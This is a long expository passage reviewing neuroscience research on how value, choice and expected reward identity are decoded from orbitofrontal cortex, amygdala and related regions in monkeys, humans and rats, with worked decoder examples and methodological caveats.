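The coming choice can be decoded from the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, before it can be decoded from the OFC. Balewski, Knudsen and Wallis (2022) recorded from both areas in *Fast and slow contributions to decision-making in corticostriatal circuits*. A brief, early signal in the caudate predicted the response and coincided with the monkey's first glance, while OFC activity represented the options in turn, more slowly.

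### How well population value predicts choice

Choices between equally good options are a demanding test of a value decoder, because the offers give no reason to expect one choice over the other. Vincent McGinty and Shira Lupkin of Rutgers University used this test in a 2023 study, which McGinty described to Fadelli (2023) in *New insight on the role of the primate orbitofrontal cortex*. Monkeys chose between two objects on a screen, each worth one to five drops of juice, and the two objects often looked different but were worth the same amount. The researchers recorded dozens of OFC neurons at once and used a linear decoder, with weights based on each neuron's sensitivity to value, to get one number per trial.

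Trial-to-trial variation in that number helped explain which of the two equal objects the monkey took. Individual neurons showed only a weak relation to choice, as in earlier studies. Those weak results had been puzzling because damage to the OFC impairs this kind of decision. The pooled signal suggests that the relation existed but was too small to see in a single noisy neuron.

McGinty and Lupkin also looked for the patterns of activity that best predicted choice, whether or not they were related to value. These patterns only partly overlapped with the value patterns. A decoder trained on the amount of juice would therefore miss some of the activity related to choice. McGinty suggested that the missed activity might reflect other variables that affect a decision, such as the probability of reward.

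The type of signal also matters. Sharma, Lupkin and McGinty (2024), in *Orbitofrontal high-gamma reflects spike-dissociable value and decision mechanisms*, compared spikes with high-gamma activity, the fast electrical fluctuations that an electrode picks up from surrounding tissue. Pooled spiking predicted the monkeys' choices better than high-gamma activity did. This is relevant to human research because many recordings from patients consist of high-gamma activity.

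If the alternation in the OFC affects the choice, it should also affect regions that prepare the movement. Balewski and colleagues recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex at the same time as the OFC. The direction of the coming movement became steadily easier to decode from the anterior cingulate over about the last 300 milliseconds before the lever moved. This direction signal was stronger a tenth of a second after the OFC entered a state matching the chosen option than after it entered a state matching the rejected option. The researchers compared states from the same trials and at matching times, so the difference was not simply due to easier trials or later moments. The effect was modest in single neurons. Of 184 anterior cingulate neurons that distinguished left from right, 18 (10%) fired more when the OFC state matched the option on their preferred side, and 2 fired more when it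 matched the option on the other side.

### Separating value from choice and expected reward

A value decoder could be detecting the animal's choice instead of value, since animals usually choose the better option. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, designed a task that separates the two. A monkey saw an offer of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 drops of juice. It could accept by keeping its eyes on a point for 4 seconds (6.5 for the second monkey), which takes effort, or refuse by looking away. The experimenters could then distinguish the size of the offer, the choice, and the reward the monkey should expect, which is the offer if it accepts and zero if it refuses.

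Most of the 410 recorded units, which included single neurons and small clusters, did not specialise in one of these variables. This differs from the cell classes of the juice-choice experiments. But a weighted sum can separate variables that are mixed in every neuron. Suppose two neurons follow these rules, where d is the number of drops offered and c is 1 if the monkey accepts and 0 if it refuses:

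rate of A = 2d + 6c

rate of B = 10 + d − 3c

The offer can't be determined from either rate alone, but it can be from A + 2B = 20 + 4d, which depends only on the offer. Similarly, A − 2B = 12c − 20 depends only on the choice. For an offer of 4 drops, the rates are 14 and 11 if the monkey accepts and 8 and 14 if it refuses, so A + 2B is 36 either way. Each set of weights on A and B defines what neuroscientists call a dimension of the population's activity. Kimmel and colleagues found separate dimensions for offer size, choice and expected reward. A downstream region could in principle read any of them through connections of fixed strength.

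Activity along the offer dimension differed between large and small offers soon after the offer appeared, but the difference had vanished 1.5 seconds later, when the monkey still had most of the work to do. A researcher who trained a decoder on the offer period and used it during the work might wrongly conclude that the monkey had lost interest in the juice. At that point, the decoder would need to use the dimension for expected reward instead. Information about the previous trial had moved to a separate set of dimensions, which reduces the risk of mistaking the previous offer for the current one.

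The experimenters recorded only about three or four units per session and averaged their activity over trials. Their results show that the variables can be separated in principle, but not how accurately this could be done on a single trial.

### Training at one moment and testing at another

Enel, Wallis and Rich (2020), in *Stable and dynamic representations of value in the prefrontal cortex*, studied how the code for value changes over time, using the same kind of pictures as Rich and Wallis. A single picture appeared for about half a second, and the reward came more than two seconds after it vanished. They pooled 798 OFC units from all sessions. A decoder trained and tested on activity from a quarter of a second after the picture appeared identified which of four values it had 93.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

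They then trained a decoder at each moment of the wait and tested it at every other moment. If the code never changed, every pairing would be equally accurate, whereas if it changed constantly, a decoder would work only at the moment it was trained on. OFC activity fell between these extremes. Decoders transferred fairly well between moments from about half a second after the picture appeared until the monkey received a signal to move a joystick, but poorly before and after that period.

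The behaviour of individual units explains the mixture. About 73% encoded value at some point before the reward, but only 7% did so for more than half of the wait. Even so, Enel and colleagues could extract a stable reading by choosing the right units and weights. Suppose neuron A fires 2 spikes per second for each unit of value early in the wait and then falls silent, while neuron B is silent early and fires at that rate later. For a value of 3, A fires 6 spikes per second early and B fires 6 later. A decoder trained only on the early period gives all its weight to A, so it estimates 3 at first and 0 later. A decoder trained on both periods can halve the sum of the two rates and estimate 3 throughout.

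A decoder that has to work over a whole trial therefore needs training data from the whole trial. If it is trained on data from only one moment, its value estimate may fall later in the trial either because the animal expects less or because different neurons now encode the value.

Some neurons suit a lasting decoder better than others. Cavanagh, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Autocorrelation structure at rest predicts value correlates of single neurons*, measured how quickly each neuron's firing fluctuated while a monkey looked at a point before the trial. OFC neurons with slow fluctuations carried more information about the value of the chosen option, both at the choice and when the reward arrived. The method is limited because the researchers could estimate the speed of fluctuation for only 446 of 857 neurons across three frontal areas.

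### Single neurons in people

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures start, and some patients agree to take part in experiments during their stay. Gill, Omidbeigi and colleagues (2025), in *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons*, recorded from nine such patients as they chose between $10 after a delay of up to a year and a smaller sum at once. The researchers described each patient's impatience with the formula

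subjective value = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the delayed amount, D is the delay in days, and k is the patient's discount rate. The more patient group had an average k of 0.0015, at which $10 in 60 days is worth about $9.17 now. At the average k of the impatient group, 0.17, it is worth less than $1.

The recordings yielded 193 units, nearly all of them single neurons. For each region, the researchers combined the units that predicted choice and trained a decoder to predict whether the patient was about to take the immediate or the delayed money. They balanced the two kinds of choice so that chance accuracy was about 50%, and confirmed this by shuffling the labels.

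| Region | Units recorded | Units used to decode choice | Average best accuracy of one unit | Accuracy of the combined units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFC | 50 | 48 | 59.8% | 78% |
| Amygdala | 68 | 51 | 57.8% | 72.6% |
| Hippocampus | 75 | 51 | 58.6% | 73.8% |

The options swapped places on the screen from trial to trial, so the decoder was not just detecting which button the patient would press. But it decoded a choice between two kinds of offer, not how much the patient valued either one. A separate decoder distinguished hard choices, those where the options' subjective values were within $1 of each other, from easy ones. It was right 67% of the time in the OFC, 74% in the amygdala and 66% in the hippocampus.

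The accuracies for choice are probably somewhat too high. Gill and colleagues selected units that had already predicted choice, and used each unit's activity from the half-second in which it predicted choice best. They tested the combined decoder on trials they had also used for this selection, so the test was not fully independent. The test was also small, because the patient with the fewest trials of one kind limited how many could be used from everyone. This left about ten test trials in each round, and accuracy varied by about 13 percentage points between rounds. Since the decoder combined neurons from nine people, 78% is not the accuracy to expect when decoding a single choice from one person's neurons.

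High-gamma recordings give more direct evidence about value in people. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (2023), epilepsy patients took part in an auction where they repeatedly stated how much snack foods were worth to them. High-gamma activity rose with subjective value at many sites, including some in the OFC. At other OFC sites, the signal also depended on the value of previous snacks.

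### What functional MRI adds

Functional MRI can cover the whole brain of a healthy person, so it can help test whether different kinds of goods share one value signal. Vikram Chib and colleagues used it this way in *Evidence for a common representation of decision values* (2009). People in a scanner made real purchasing decisions about food, other consumer goods and monetary gambles. Activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps the medial OFC, rose with the value of all three. A shared signal would let a person compare a sandwich with a book. But different, intermingled cells within the same voxels could be responding to food and to money.

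Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable combined 206 fMRI studies in *The valuation system* (2013). Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum reliably increased with subjective value, both when people faced a decision and when they received the outcome. This held for money and for rewards such as food. In other regions, including the anterior insula, some studies found more activity for higher value and others found less. This could happen if these regions respond to anything important, whether good or bad.

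Value is harder to decode from the OFC with a scanner. Yan, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate Neural Representations of Value during Reward Anticipation and Consummation*, had people respond quickly to a target to win money or avoid losing it. Average OFC activity did not change measurably with the amount at stake. The pattern across voxels did reflect the amount once people learned the result, but the effect fell short of statistical significance while they were waiting to respond.

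These studies relate brain activity to value across many trials, usually taking a person's ratings or choices as the true values. But an item's value may change during the experiment. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg and colleagues found that values updated over a series of food choices explained both the choices and the ventromedial prefrontal signal better than fixed ratings collected beforehand. Some of a decoder's apparent error may therefore come from the ratings used to judge it.

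The main obstacle on a single trial is the slow fMRI response. The monkeys' OFC switched between options several times in less than a second, too fast for fMRI to separate. If a person's OFC does the same, the scanner blends the two values, and a middling estimate could come from someone choosing between a very good option and a poor one, or between two mediocre ones.

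## Which reward is expected: outcome identity in lateral orbitofrontal cortex

fMRI is too slow to follow a choice, but it can measure an expectation that lasts several seconds, because the response has time to build up. For example, if a symbol on a screen always precedes the smell of orange, a person who sees the symbol expects orange until the smell arrives. Researchers have used such cues to test whether the OFC represents which reward is coming separately from how good it is. Much of the human evidence comes from the laboratory of Thorsten Kahnt (now at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse), which uses food smells as rewards.

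### Two odours of equal worth

Experimenters can use two rewards that a person likes equally, so that a decoder must distinguish them by identity rather than value. Food odours suit this purpose because hungry people enjoy them, a machine can deliver them inside a scanner, and diluting an odour makes it less pleasant without making it smell like a different food.

Kahnt (2022), in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making*, describes how Howard and colleagues (2015) used these properties. For each participant, they chose one sweet and one savoury odour that the person rated as equally pleasant. They diluted both to make weaker versions, which participants liked less, and paired each of the four odours with its own visual symbol. They showed participants the symbols in the scanner and applied multivoxel pattern analysis to the responses.

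The strong sweet and strong savoury odours were rated equally pleasant, so a pattern that differs between them can't reflect rated pleasantness. A pattern that separates both strong odours from both weak ones follows value. Patterns in the lateral OFC, the anterior cingulate cortex and the hippocampus distinguished the two foods, while patterns in the medial OFC followed value regardless of the food. But strength and pleasantness rose together, so decoding of value could have relied on the expected strength of the smell instead.

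Kahnt considers distinguishing two foods a stricter test of outcome identity coding than distinguishing food from money, because people prepare differently for eating and for being paid, and a decoder could detect that preparation rather than the reward's identity.

The brain could also encode value differently for each kind of reward. McNamee, Rangel and O'Doherty (2013) tested this by asking people in a scanner how much they would pay for foods, sums of money and small consumer goods. They trained a decoder to separate high-value from low-value items in one category and tested it on another. This is a stricter test for a shared code than measuring average activity, as Chib and colleagues did.

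In part of the medial prefrontal cortex, above the OFC, a decoder trained on any one category could also decode value in the other two. In the medial OFC, one area had a value code specific to food and another had one specific to consumer goods. There was no code specific to money, perhaps because money has value only for what it can buy. Kahnt summarises these results as a lateral code tied to the category and a medial code independent of it. But McNamee and colleagues found the category-specific codes in the medial OFC, so the division between lateral identity codes and medial value codes is only rough.

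### Errors about identity

People also have to learn which reward a cue predicts, and to relearn it when the reward changes. The usual prediction error, the value of the reward received minus the value expected, doesn't help if the new reward is as good as the old one. For example, if a person values the smells of strawberry and potato chips at 3 each, and expects strawberry but gets potato chips, the error is 3 − 3 = 0. A brain that learned only from this error would keep expecting strawberry.

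In *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations*, Howard and Kahnt (2018) looked for a second kind of error. Their 23 hungry participants saw two symbols, one leading to the strong version of a food odour and the other to the weak version. Every 9 or 12 trials, without warning, the experimenters either swapped the strong and weak odours between the symbols or replaced both with the equally pleasant odours of a different food. Participants switched to the other symbol after a swap, but after a change of food they mostly stayed with the symbol that led to the strong odour, although they chose it slightly less often at first.

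Activity in the midbrain, where the dopamine neurons are, rose when participants received a better odour than expected. It also rose when the food changed but the pleasantness did not. Howard and Kahnt found that participants with large responses to one change of food tended to have large responses to the other (r = 0.49), as expected if the midbrain responds to any mismatch. Hidden preferences would predict the opposite pattern. For a participant who liked strawberry more than chips, a change to strawberry would be a pleasant surprise and a change to chips a disappointment, so a large response to one change should go with a small response to the other.

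When the symbols appeared, OFC patterns were more similar between trials with the same expected food than between trials with different expected foods. The OFC patterns did not measurably depend on which symbol currently led to the strong odour, whereas amygdala patterns did. After a change of food, the OFC pattern changed more in participants with larger midbrain identity errors (correlation 0.48), which accounted for about 23% of the variation between people in this change.

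A correlation can't show whether either region affects the other. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Midbrain signaling of identity prediction errors depends on orbitofrontal cortex networks*, intervened with magnetic pulses. Because the OFC is too deep to stimulate directly, they targeted a spot on the side of the prefrontal cortex that is strongly connected to it. Their 31 participants predicted which of three equally pleasant odours would follow each cue, and the pairings changed from time to time. Liu and colleagues modelled learning with a rule of this form:

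new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation)

The outcome for each odour is 1 if the odour arrives and 0 if it does not, and α is the learning rate. When chips replace strawberry, the expectation of chips starts at 0. After one trial it reaches 0.9 if α = 0.9, leaving an error of 0.1 on the next trial, but only 0.5 if α = 0.5, leaving an error of 0.5. If the stimulation slowed learning, the midbrain should therefore respond to the new odour for longer.

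After real stimulation, the midbrain response fell more slowly following a change than it did after sham stimulation (p = 0.037), and the identity patterns in the lateral OFC were weaker (p = 0.032). Participants also made worse predictions, but only in the first of three scanning runs, and those whose OFC patterns weakened most did not predict noticeably worse than the others. The pulses also altered activity at the stimulated site. The experiment therefore supports a role for a network that includes the lateral OFC, but it does not isolate the OFC's own contribution.

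### Expecting something neutral

Food odours are rewards, and the OFC might represent the identity of rewards only. *Evidence for model-based encoding of Pavlovian contingencies in the human brain* (Pauli, Gentile and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the OFC also represents the identity of an expected picture. On each trial, participants saw two abstract images in turn, then received juice or a tasteless liquid. The first image usually predicted which of two images, X or Y, would come second.

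Pauli and colleagues trained a decoder on brain responses to X and Y, then tested it on responses to the first image, before X or Y appeared. X preceded juice in half of the sessions and Y in the other half, so a decoder that had learned only "juice" or "no juice" would not have distinguished X from Y. The decoder performed above chance in an area they call the central OFC. A separate decoder in the lateral OFC detected whether the first image predicted juice.

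The two areas given these labels were both about 34 mm from the midline of the brain, on opposite sides. The area where Howard and Kahnt found odour identity was 32 mm from it. Laboratories evidently draw the border between central and lateral OFC in different places, so comparing labels alone can suggest a disagreement where the locations are similar. Here, the labels seem to reverse the earlier finding of identity in the lateral OFC.

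The evidence from Pauli and colleagues is weaker than the study's design would suggest. The decoders' accuracy was low and unrelated to how well the 25 participants had learned the sequences or how much their liking for the images had changed. In the caudate nucleus, by contrast, identity signals were more decodable in participants who could report the associations better (r = 0.64). Pauli and colleagues suggest that the OFC may hold the associations while the striatum uses them to guide behaviour.

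### From expectation to choice

The decoded identity in these experiments was mostly unconnected to any decision. Witkowski, Henein and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices*, tested whether it predicts what people later choose. Thirty people who had fasted for at least four hours took part on two days. On the first day, each learned in the scanner that two symbols predicted one food odour, such as orange, and two others predicted an equally pleasant one, such as popcorn. They then played a game outside the scanner in which they chose one of two planets to search for a reward. Three of the six planets in the game yielded one odour and three yielded the other.

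On the second day, up to two weeks later, participants played the game in the scanner, now with two of the symbols appearing before the planets. On "aligned" trials both symbols predicted the same odour, and on "competing" trials they predicted different ones. The symbols did not affect which odour a planet would yield, and participants received no odours until the end of each block. They still chose orange planets more often than chance after two orange symbols, and popcorn planets more often after two popcorn symbols. On competing trials their choices split almost evenly.

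To measure expectations, the researchers averaged the patterns from the first day into two templates, one for each odour. They correlated the pattern from every trial on the second day with both templates and subtracted one correlation from the other. If the activity after two orange symbols correlates 0.12 with the orange template and 0.07 with the popcorn template, the score is 0.05. A positive score means the pattern looks more like an expectation of orange. The researchers repeated this calculation in many small spheres of voxels across the lateral OFC and the amygdala, and corrected the results for the number of places they searched.

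| Test in the left lateral OFC | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned trials: pattern matches the predicted odour | 3.12 | 0.033 (corrected) |
| The same, with no symbol shared between template and trial | 2.32 | 0.014 |
| Competing trials: pattern matches the odour chosen later | 2.51 | 0.009 |
| The same, with no symbol shared | 2.21 | 0.018 |
| Competing trials, region defined from other participants | 1.66 | 0.054 |
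| The same, with no symbol shared | 1.84 | 0.038 |

The tests with no shared symbol rule out the possibility that the pattern reflects what the symbols look like. Two symbols predicted orange, so the researchers could build a template from one and test it on trials that showed only the other. The effect in the visual cortex was the strongest anywhere in the brain on the first test (t = 6.46), but it disappeared when template and trial shared no symbol (t = 0.44). The effect in the lateral OFC remained. However, the researchers ran this check on voxels they had selected using the same aligned trials, so it does not independently confirm that the lateral OFC carries outcome identity.

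In the competing trials, both odours had a symbol on the screen, and the lateral OFC pattern tended to resemble the template for the odour the participant then chose. This links the expectation to behaviour, but the result depends somewhat on which voxels are included in the region. Witkowski and colleagues first selected them using the aligned trials of all 30 participants. When they selected each participant's voxels using only the other 29, so that nobody's own data influenced the selection, the p value rose to 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This test was one-sided, counting only effects in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would give about 0.11. However, the version with no shared symbols remained significant, and a separate search of the lateral OFC found a cluster that predicted choice (corrected p = 0.015) and partly overlapped with the original region.

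These figures are evidence about people in general, but they don't show how often the decoder would correctly predict one person's next choice. A t value reflects how consistent an effect is across people. With 30 participants, a t of 2.51 means the average score was a little under half a standard deviation above zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two in three people would have a positive score.

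Witkowski and colleagues could not decode the expected odour from the amygdala. They suggest that showing two symbols at once may have blurred activity specific to each, whereas the lateral OFC combines cues into one expectation. Failing to decode the odour from fMRI doesn't show that the amygdala lacks the information.

The nucleus accumbens, in the ventral striatum, seemed to affect how strongly expectations influenced choice. Participants whose accumbens responded more to the symbols were more biased by aligned symbols (corrected p = 0.008), and their choices were more predictable from lateral OFC patterns (corrected p = 0.018). The researchers also used activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex to decode which button participants would press. The planets appeared on random sides, so participants who expected orange could not know which button to press until they saw the planets.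 A stronger expectation of orange in the lateral OFC went with a stronger cingulate signal for the button that would obtain orange, but only on trials with high accumbens activity.

Witkowski and colleagues infer that the accumbens may amplify the influence of expectations on actions. A general rise in alertness could instead strengthen all three signals together, but the researchers found no similar effect when they repeated the analysis with the amygdala, mediodorsal thalamus or perirhinal cortex in place of the accumbens. Only an experiment that changes accumbens activity directly could determine which explanation is right.

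### Was value really equal?

In their commentary *Wanting this, not that*, Charbonneau and Rich (2026) argue that these results challenge theories in which the brain gives each option a single value and usually picks the highest. Under these theories, people should choose two equally pleasant odours equally often, but they favoured the one they had been led to expect. Charbonneau and Rich compare this to a child who sees a restaurant's logo and wants that particular meal, however good the food at home is.

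A defender of value theory could argue that the lateral OFC pattern might reflect how much the person wants orange compared with popcorn at that moment, as well as which of the two they expect. Witkowski and colleagues matched the odours by pleasantness ratings, but economists infer subjective value from choices. By that measure, an orange symbol that makes people choose orange has temporarily raised its subjective value. Witkowski and colleagues found no link between their decoding results and differences in rated pleasantness, which makes a lasting preference an unlikely explanation but does not exclude a brief one created by the symbols. To exclude it, the experimenters would need to measure on each trial how much of one odour a participant would give up for the other.

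### Economic value or a map of the task

The same ambiguity affects the larger dispute between value theory, which holds that the OFC represents what options are worth, and the theory that it represents a map of the task, often called a cognitive map. "The orange symbol is showing, and orange will follow" would be one state on such a map, and the value of orange would be one feature of that state.

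The best evidence for value theory comes from the juice-choice experiments, in which neurons' firing closely matched the monkeys' preferences. This match would be a strange coincidence if the cells had no role in valuation. Electrical stimulation of the central OFC also biases choices. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* explains that the theory is appealing because reducing every option to one number makes any two options comparable.

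But OFC neurons also carry information that has little to do with value. Barack recounts that they encode the current rule in tasks where the rule changes. In a human experiment by Schuck and colleagues, participants saw a face and a house superimposed and judged whether one of them was old or young. A change in age signalled a switch between judging faces and judging houses, so participants had to remember things that were no longer on the screen. Activity patterns in the medial OFC carried the hidden information they needed, including the category of the previous trial. A signal for economic value would not need to include this information. *Orbitofrontal-sensory cortical interactions in learning and adaptive decision-making* cites evidence that the medial OFC encodes visible and hidden variables that matter for the current task, but not irrelevant ones. According to *Context-dependent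 decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit*, groups of OFC neurons in rats came to reflect the structure shared by several odour problems, although OFC activity differs strikingly between rodents and primates.

Both theories have trouble explaining the effects of brain damage. Animals with OFC lesions learn which of two new objects leads to food as quickly as healthy animals do, which is surprising if the OFC represents value. Older studies found that these animals struggled when the experimenter reversed the two objects' rewards. Map theory can explain this, because an animal without a map would treat the situations before and after the reversal as the same state and have to unlearn the old values slowly instead of switching to a second set. But more recent lesion studies found no difficulty with reversals, which removes some of the support for this explanation. In another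 experiment, monkeys had to choose from one set of pictures four times and then once from a second set, with nothing on the screen to show where they were in the sequence. Monkeys with extensive OFC damage did as well as healthy ones, so some other region must have kept track of this hidden state. The hippocampus and the anterior cingulate are candidates, since both also represent task states.

Barack uses this dispute to explain how theories of brain regions change. Each side starts from a hypothesis about which inputs the region turns into which outputs, and that hypothesis determines which findings seem relevant. Padoa-Schioppa, for example, distinguishes the values used in choosing from the values used in learning. If the OFC computes only the first kind, lesions that leave learning intact don't contradict the theory. The distinction is reasonable, but it protects the theory from evidence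 that once looked like a direct test of it.

Knudsen and Wallis combine the two theories, proposing that other regions can represent the states of a task while the central OFC sets or updates their values. Barack points out that this still doesn't fit the finding that animals with lesions learn initial values normally, so its supporters might have to limit the OFC's role to updating. Recordings also complicate the idea of a single value for each option. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) showed monkeys options whose attributes had separate cues. OFC neurons encoded the value of the attribute the monkey was attending to, independently of the same option's other attributes. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv go further and question whether the brain computes economic value at all.

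An identity decoder can succeed under both theories, but they differ over what it has decoded. Suppose the OFC contains some cells for the value of orange and others for the value of popcorn, like the offer value cells in monkeys. Each group fires 5 spikes per second at rest and 2 more for each unit of value when its own odour is expected. If both odours are worth 4, an orange cue produces rates of 13 in the orange cells and 5 in the popcorn cells, and a popcorn cue produces the reverse. A decoder would distinguish the odours easily even though every cell encodes value. If both odours were worth only 1, the rates would be 7 and 5, and the odours would be harder to tell apart. On the map theory, the pattern could identify the expected odour just as clearly even if the person didn't want it. Pauli and colleagues' decoding of neutral pictures is easier to explain on the map theory, but changing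 how much people want a particular food is a more direct test.

What a value decoder measures also depends on which theory is right. If the OFC computes economic value, a decoder with fixed weights measures the quantity the region computes, although it may need recalibrating when the range of values or the set of goods changes. If the OFC represents a map, the decoder may have learned to recognise states that happened to be valuable during training, and it could fail when the same value occurs in an unfamiliar state. An experimenter can check for this by changing the task rule while keeping the rewards equally attractive. A decoder that reads only value should give the same estimate before and after the change.

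## Good, bad and specific: what amygdala activity reveals

Experimenters can also change a cue's value while keeping the cue itself the same. An influential set of amygdala recordings used this approach to distinguish neurons that track a picture's value from those that track its appearance.

### Positive and negative neurons

Paton, Belova and colleagues (2006), in *The primate amygdala represents the positive and negative value of visual stimuli*, showed two monkeys abstract pictures. One picture led to a drink, another to a puff of air in the face, and a third to nothing. In the short gap between picture and outcome, the monkeys licked the spout if they expected the drink and closed their eyes if they expected the puff. Once the monkeys had learned what each picture led to, the experimenters swapped the outcomes of the good and bad pictures without warning. The swap should change a neuron's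 response to a picture if the neuron follows value, but not if it responds only to how the picture looks.

Of 196 neurons, 100 (51%) responded differently to the same picture depending on what it predicted. Sixty-one fired more when it predicted the drink, and 39 fired more when it predicted the puff. In one example neuron, value accounted for 65% of the variation in spike count during the gap, and the picture's appearance accounted for 8%. If the counts follow bell curves, someone guessing from a single count whether the monkey expected the drink or the puff would be right about 90% of the time. Researchers usually pick a clear case as their example, so guesses based on most other neurons would be less accurate.

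While a picture was on the screen, many neurons responded to which picture it was as well as its value, but after it vanished their activity mostly reflected value. The pattern changed again when the outcome arrived. Of the 61 neurons that preferred good pictures, 34 also fired more when the air puff arrived. A decoder trained on responses to the pictures could therefore make serious errors when applied to responses to the outcomes.

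On average, the neurons switched within a trial or two of the change in the monkeys' behaviour. Licking and eye closing did not explain the firing. This timing would be expected if the monkeys relied on these neurons, but the neurons and the behaviour could both have followed a signal from elsewhere.

The experiment had only one good outcome and one bad one, so a neuron that seems to encode value might instead encode whether the outcome was drink or air. In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) largely avoided this problem by varying the size and probability of rewards. They gave two monkeys three gambles, ranked from best to worst, and looked for the mixture of the best and worst that a monkey liked as much as the middle one. The amygdala neurons' responses rose with probability and amount, and their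 responses to the mixture and the middle gamble became equal when the monkey was indifferent between the two, as expected of a signal for subjective value. This is good evidence that the amygdala encodes graded value as well as distinguishing good from bad.

Rodent recordings also show separate groups of neurons for cues with different meanings. *Plasticity of Fear and Safety Neurons of the Amygdala* (Sangha, 2015) reports that groups of neurons in the basal amygdala, part of the BLA, distinguished among cues for shock, safety and reward. Some responded to the safety cue but not the fear cue. *Acetylcholine is released in the basolateral amygdala in response to predictors* (Crouse, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports on mice learning that a tone signalled a chance to earn food. BLA activity at first followed collection of the food and moved to the tone only after the mice had learned the task,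 so looking for the tone's value too early would probably have missed it.

### Memory for a particular food

A rat that hears a tone and runs to its food port may know only that something good is coming, or that the food will be sugar water. Sias, Morse and colleagues (2021) tested whether the basolateral amygdala (BLA) is necessary for learning which food a cue predicts in *A bidirectional corticoamygdala circuit for the encoding and retrieval of detailed reward memories*.

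Hungry male rats heard two sounds, a tone and white noise, each lasting two minutes. About every 30 seconds, they received sugar water during one sound and food pellets during the other. Fibre photometry in 11 rats showed that BLA activity rose when a sound began and again when the rat collected the food. It did not rise when a rat checked the port and found nothing, so the movement alone can't explain the response. The BLA responded to the sounds even on the first day, but in six other rats that heard them without food, this response faded over the following sessions. The early response was therefore probably due to novelty, and the later one mostly to learning.

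The researchers then silenced BLA neurons with a light-sensitive protein for five seconds around each food delivery, when a rat can connect the food with the sound. Nine rats had the protein, and ten control rats received the light without it. Both groups learned equally well to approach the port when a sound began. But both foods arrived at the same port, so a rat could learn to approach it without knowing which food to expect.

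To test what the rats had learned, the researchers trained them to press two levers, one for sugar water and one for pellets, with no further silencing. They then played the sounds while both levers were available but neither produced food. The rats had never heard the sounds while working the levers, so a sound could guide them to the matching lever only if they remembered the particular food it predicted. Control rats pressed more on the matching lever, but rats whose BLA had been silenced during learning did not (p = 0.04 for the difference between groups). A general liking for pellets can't explain the controls' choices, because the researchers averaged over both sounds and the pellet lever matched only one of them. Silencing the BLA for the same total time between sounds had no effect.

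Silencing only the fibres that run from the lateral OFC to the BLA also prevented the specific memory from forming. In a further experiment, the researchers silenced this pathway in one hemisphere during learning and the return pathway in the other hemisphere during the test. One hemisphere therefore could not form the memory properly, and the other could not send it to the OFC. The sounds made these rats press both levers more, without favouring the matching one. Control rats with both pathways silenced in the same hemisphere chose normally. The OFC thus appears to help the BLA store which food a sound predicts, and the BLA appears to supply that information to the OFC later, when the rat chooses.

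Dopamine helps to form this memory too. In *Dopamine projections to the basolateral amygdala drive the encoding of identity-specific reward*, Sias, Jafar and colleagues (2024) silenced dopamine fibres running from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the BLA for three seconds at each food delivery. The rats again approached the port normally but could not use the sounds to choose the matching lever. In a second test, the researchers devalued one food by making rats ill after they ate it. Control rats then went to the port less during the sound for that food, whereas rats whose dopamine fibres had been silenced kept going.

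They also tested whether extra dopamine activity could create a memory that would not otherwise form. If a light already predicts pellets, a rat learns little about a sound that accompanies the light, an effect called blocking. Stimulating the dopamine fibres when the food arrived overcame blocking, and the rats later used the sound to choose the pellet lever. Yet the rats would not work to receive the stimulation, and it did not make them approach the port more. This suggests that the dopamine input links a cue to a specific food without making the cue more attractive in general. Stimulation could have spread along branches of the same neurons to other regions, but the silencing experiments don't depend on that route.

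Dopamine in the BLA behaved partly like a reward prediction error. It rose more for three pellets than for one, and with training the response moved from the food to the cue. But it also rose after an unexpected puff of air, when a prediction error for reward should fall. An observer therefore can't tell from an increase in this signal alone whether something good or bad has happened.

The rat experiments show that the BLA must be active for an animal to learn which food a cue predicts, but because fibre photometry combines the light from many neurons, they don't show that a decoder could identify that food from BLA activity. *Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making* cites recordings in which groups of BLA neurons responded selectively to particular foods. Wassum still considers it an open question how far such groups represent the specific food an animal expects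 while it is deciding.

### Choices and plans

Amygdala activity can also predict what a monkey is about to choose. *The amygdala and the pursuit of future rewards*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment that Fabian Grabenhorst and colleagues published in 2012. Monkeys repeatedly chose between saving a juice reward, which made it grow, and spending it, which meant drinking what they had accumulated. The activity of some neurons predicted whether the monkey would save or spend, independently of the reward's value and of whether the monkey would move left or right. This signal was mostly absent when the experimenters told the monkey which option to take, so it was probably related to making the decision and not just to the action that followed.

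Saving takes several choices in a row, so a monkey has to track its progress. Grabenhorst, Hernadi and Schultz (2016), in *Primate amygdala neurons evaluate the progress of self-defined economic choice sequences*, found amygdala responses that grew with each step towards the reward, even though nothing on the screen showed this progress. The rate of growth reflected the sequence the monkey was going to carry out. These responses, too, typically disappeared in instructed sequences with similar expected rewards. Decoding the rising activity as rising value would confuse the reward the monkey expected with its progress through its plan.

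The signal can change even within one choice. *A view-based decision mechanism for rewards in the primate amygdala* (2023) reports that activity patterns first encoded the value of particular objects. They then encoded whether the monkey would choose the object it was looking at or the one it had looked at before, regardless of which objects those were. When the monkey acted on its decision, the identity of the chosen object could be decoded again. As in the OFC, a decoder trained on activity at one moment may measure a different variable a second later.

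These signals may not always be necessary for choosing. *Functions of primate amygdala neurons in economic decisions and social decision simulation* notes that monkeys seem able to choose between objects when the amygdala is inactivated, provided the objects' reward values are stable. The amygdala may therefore matter most when values are changing.

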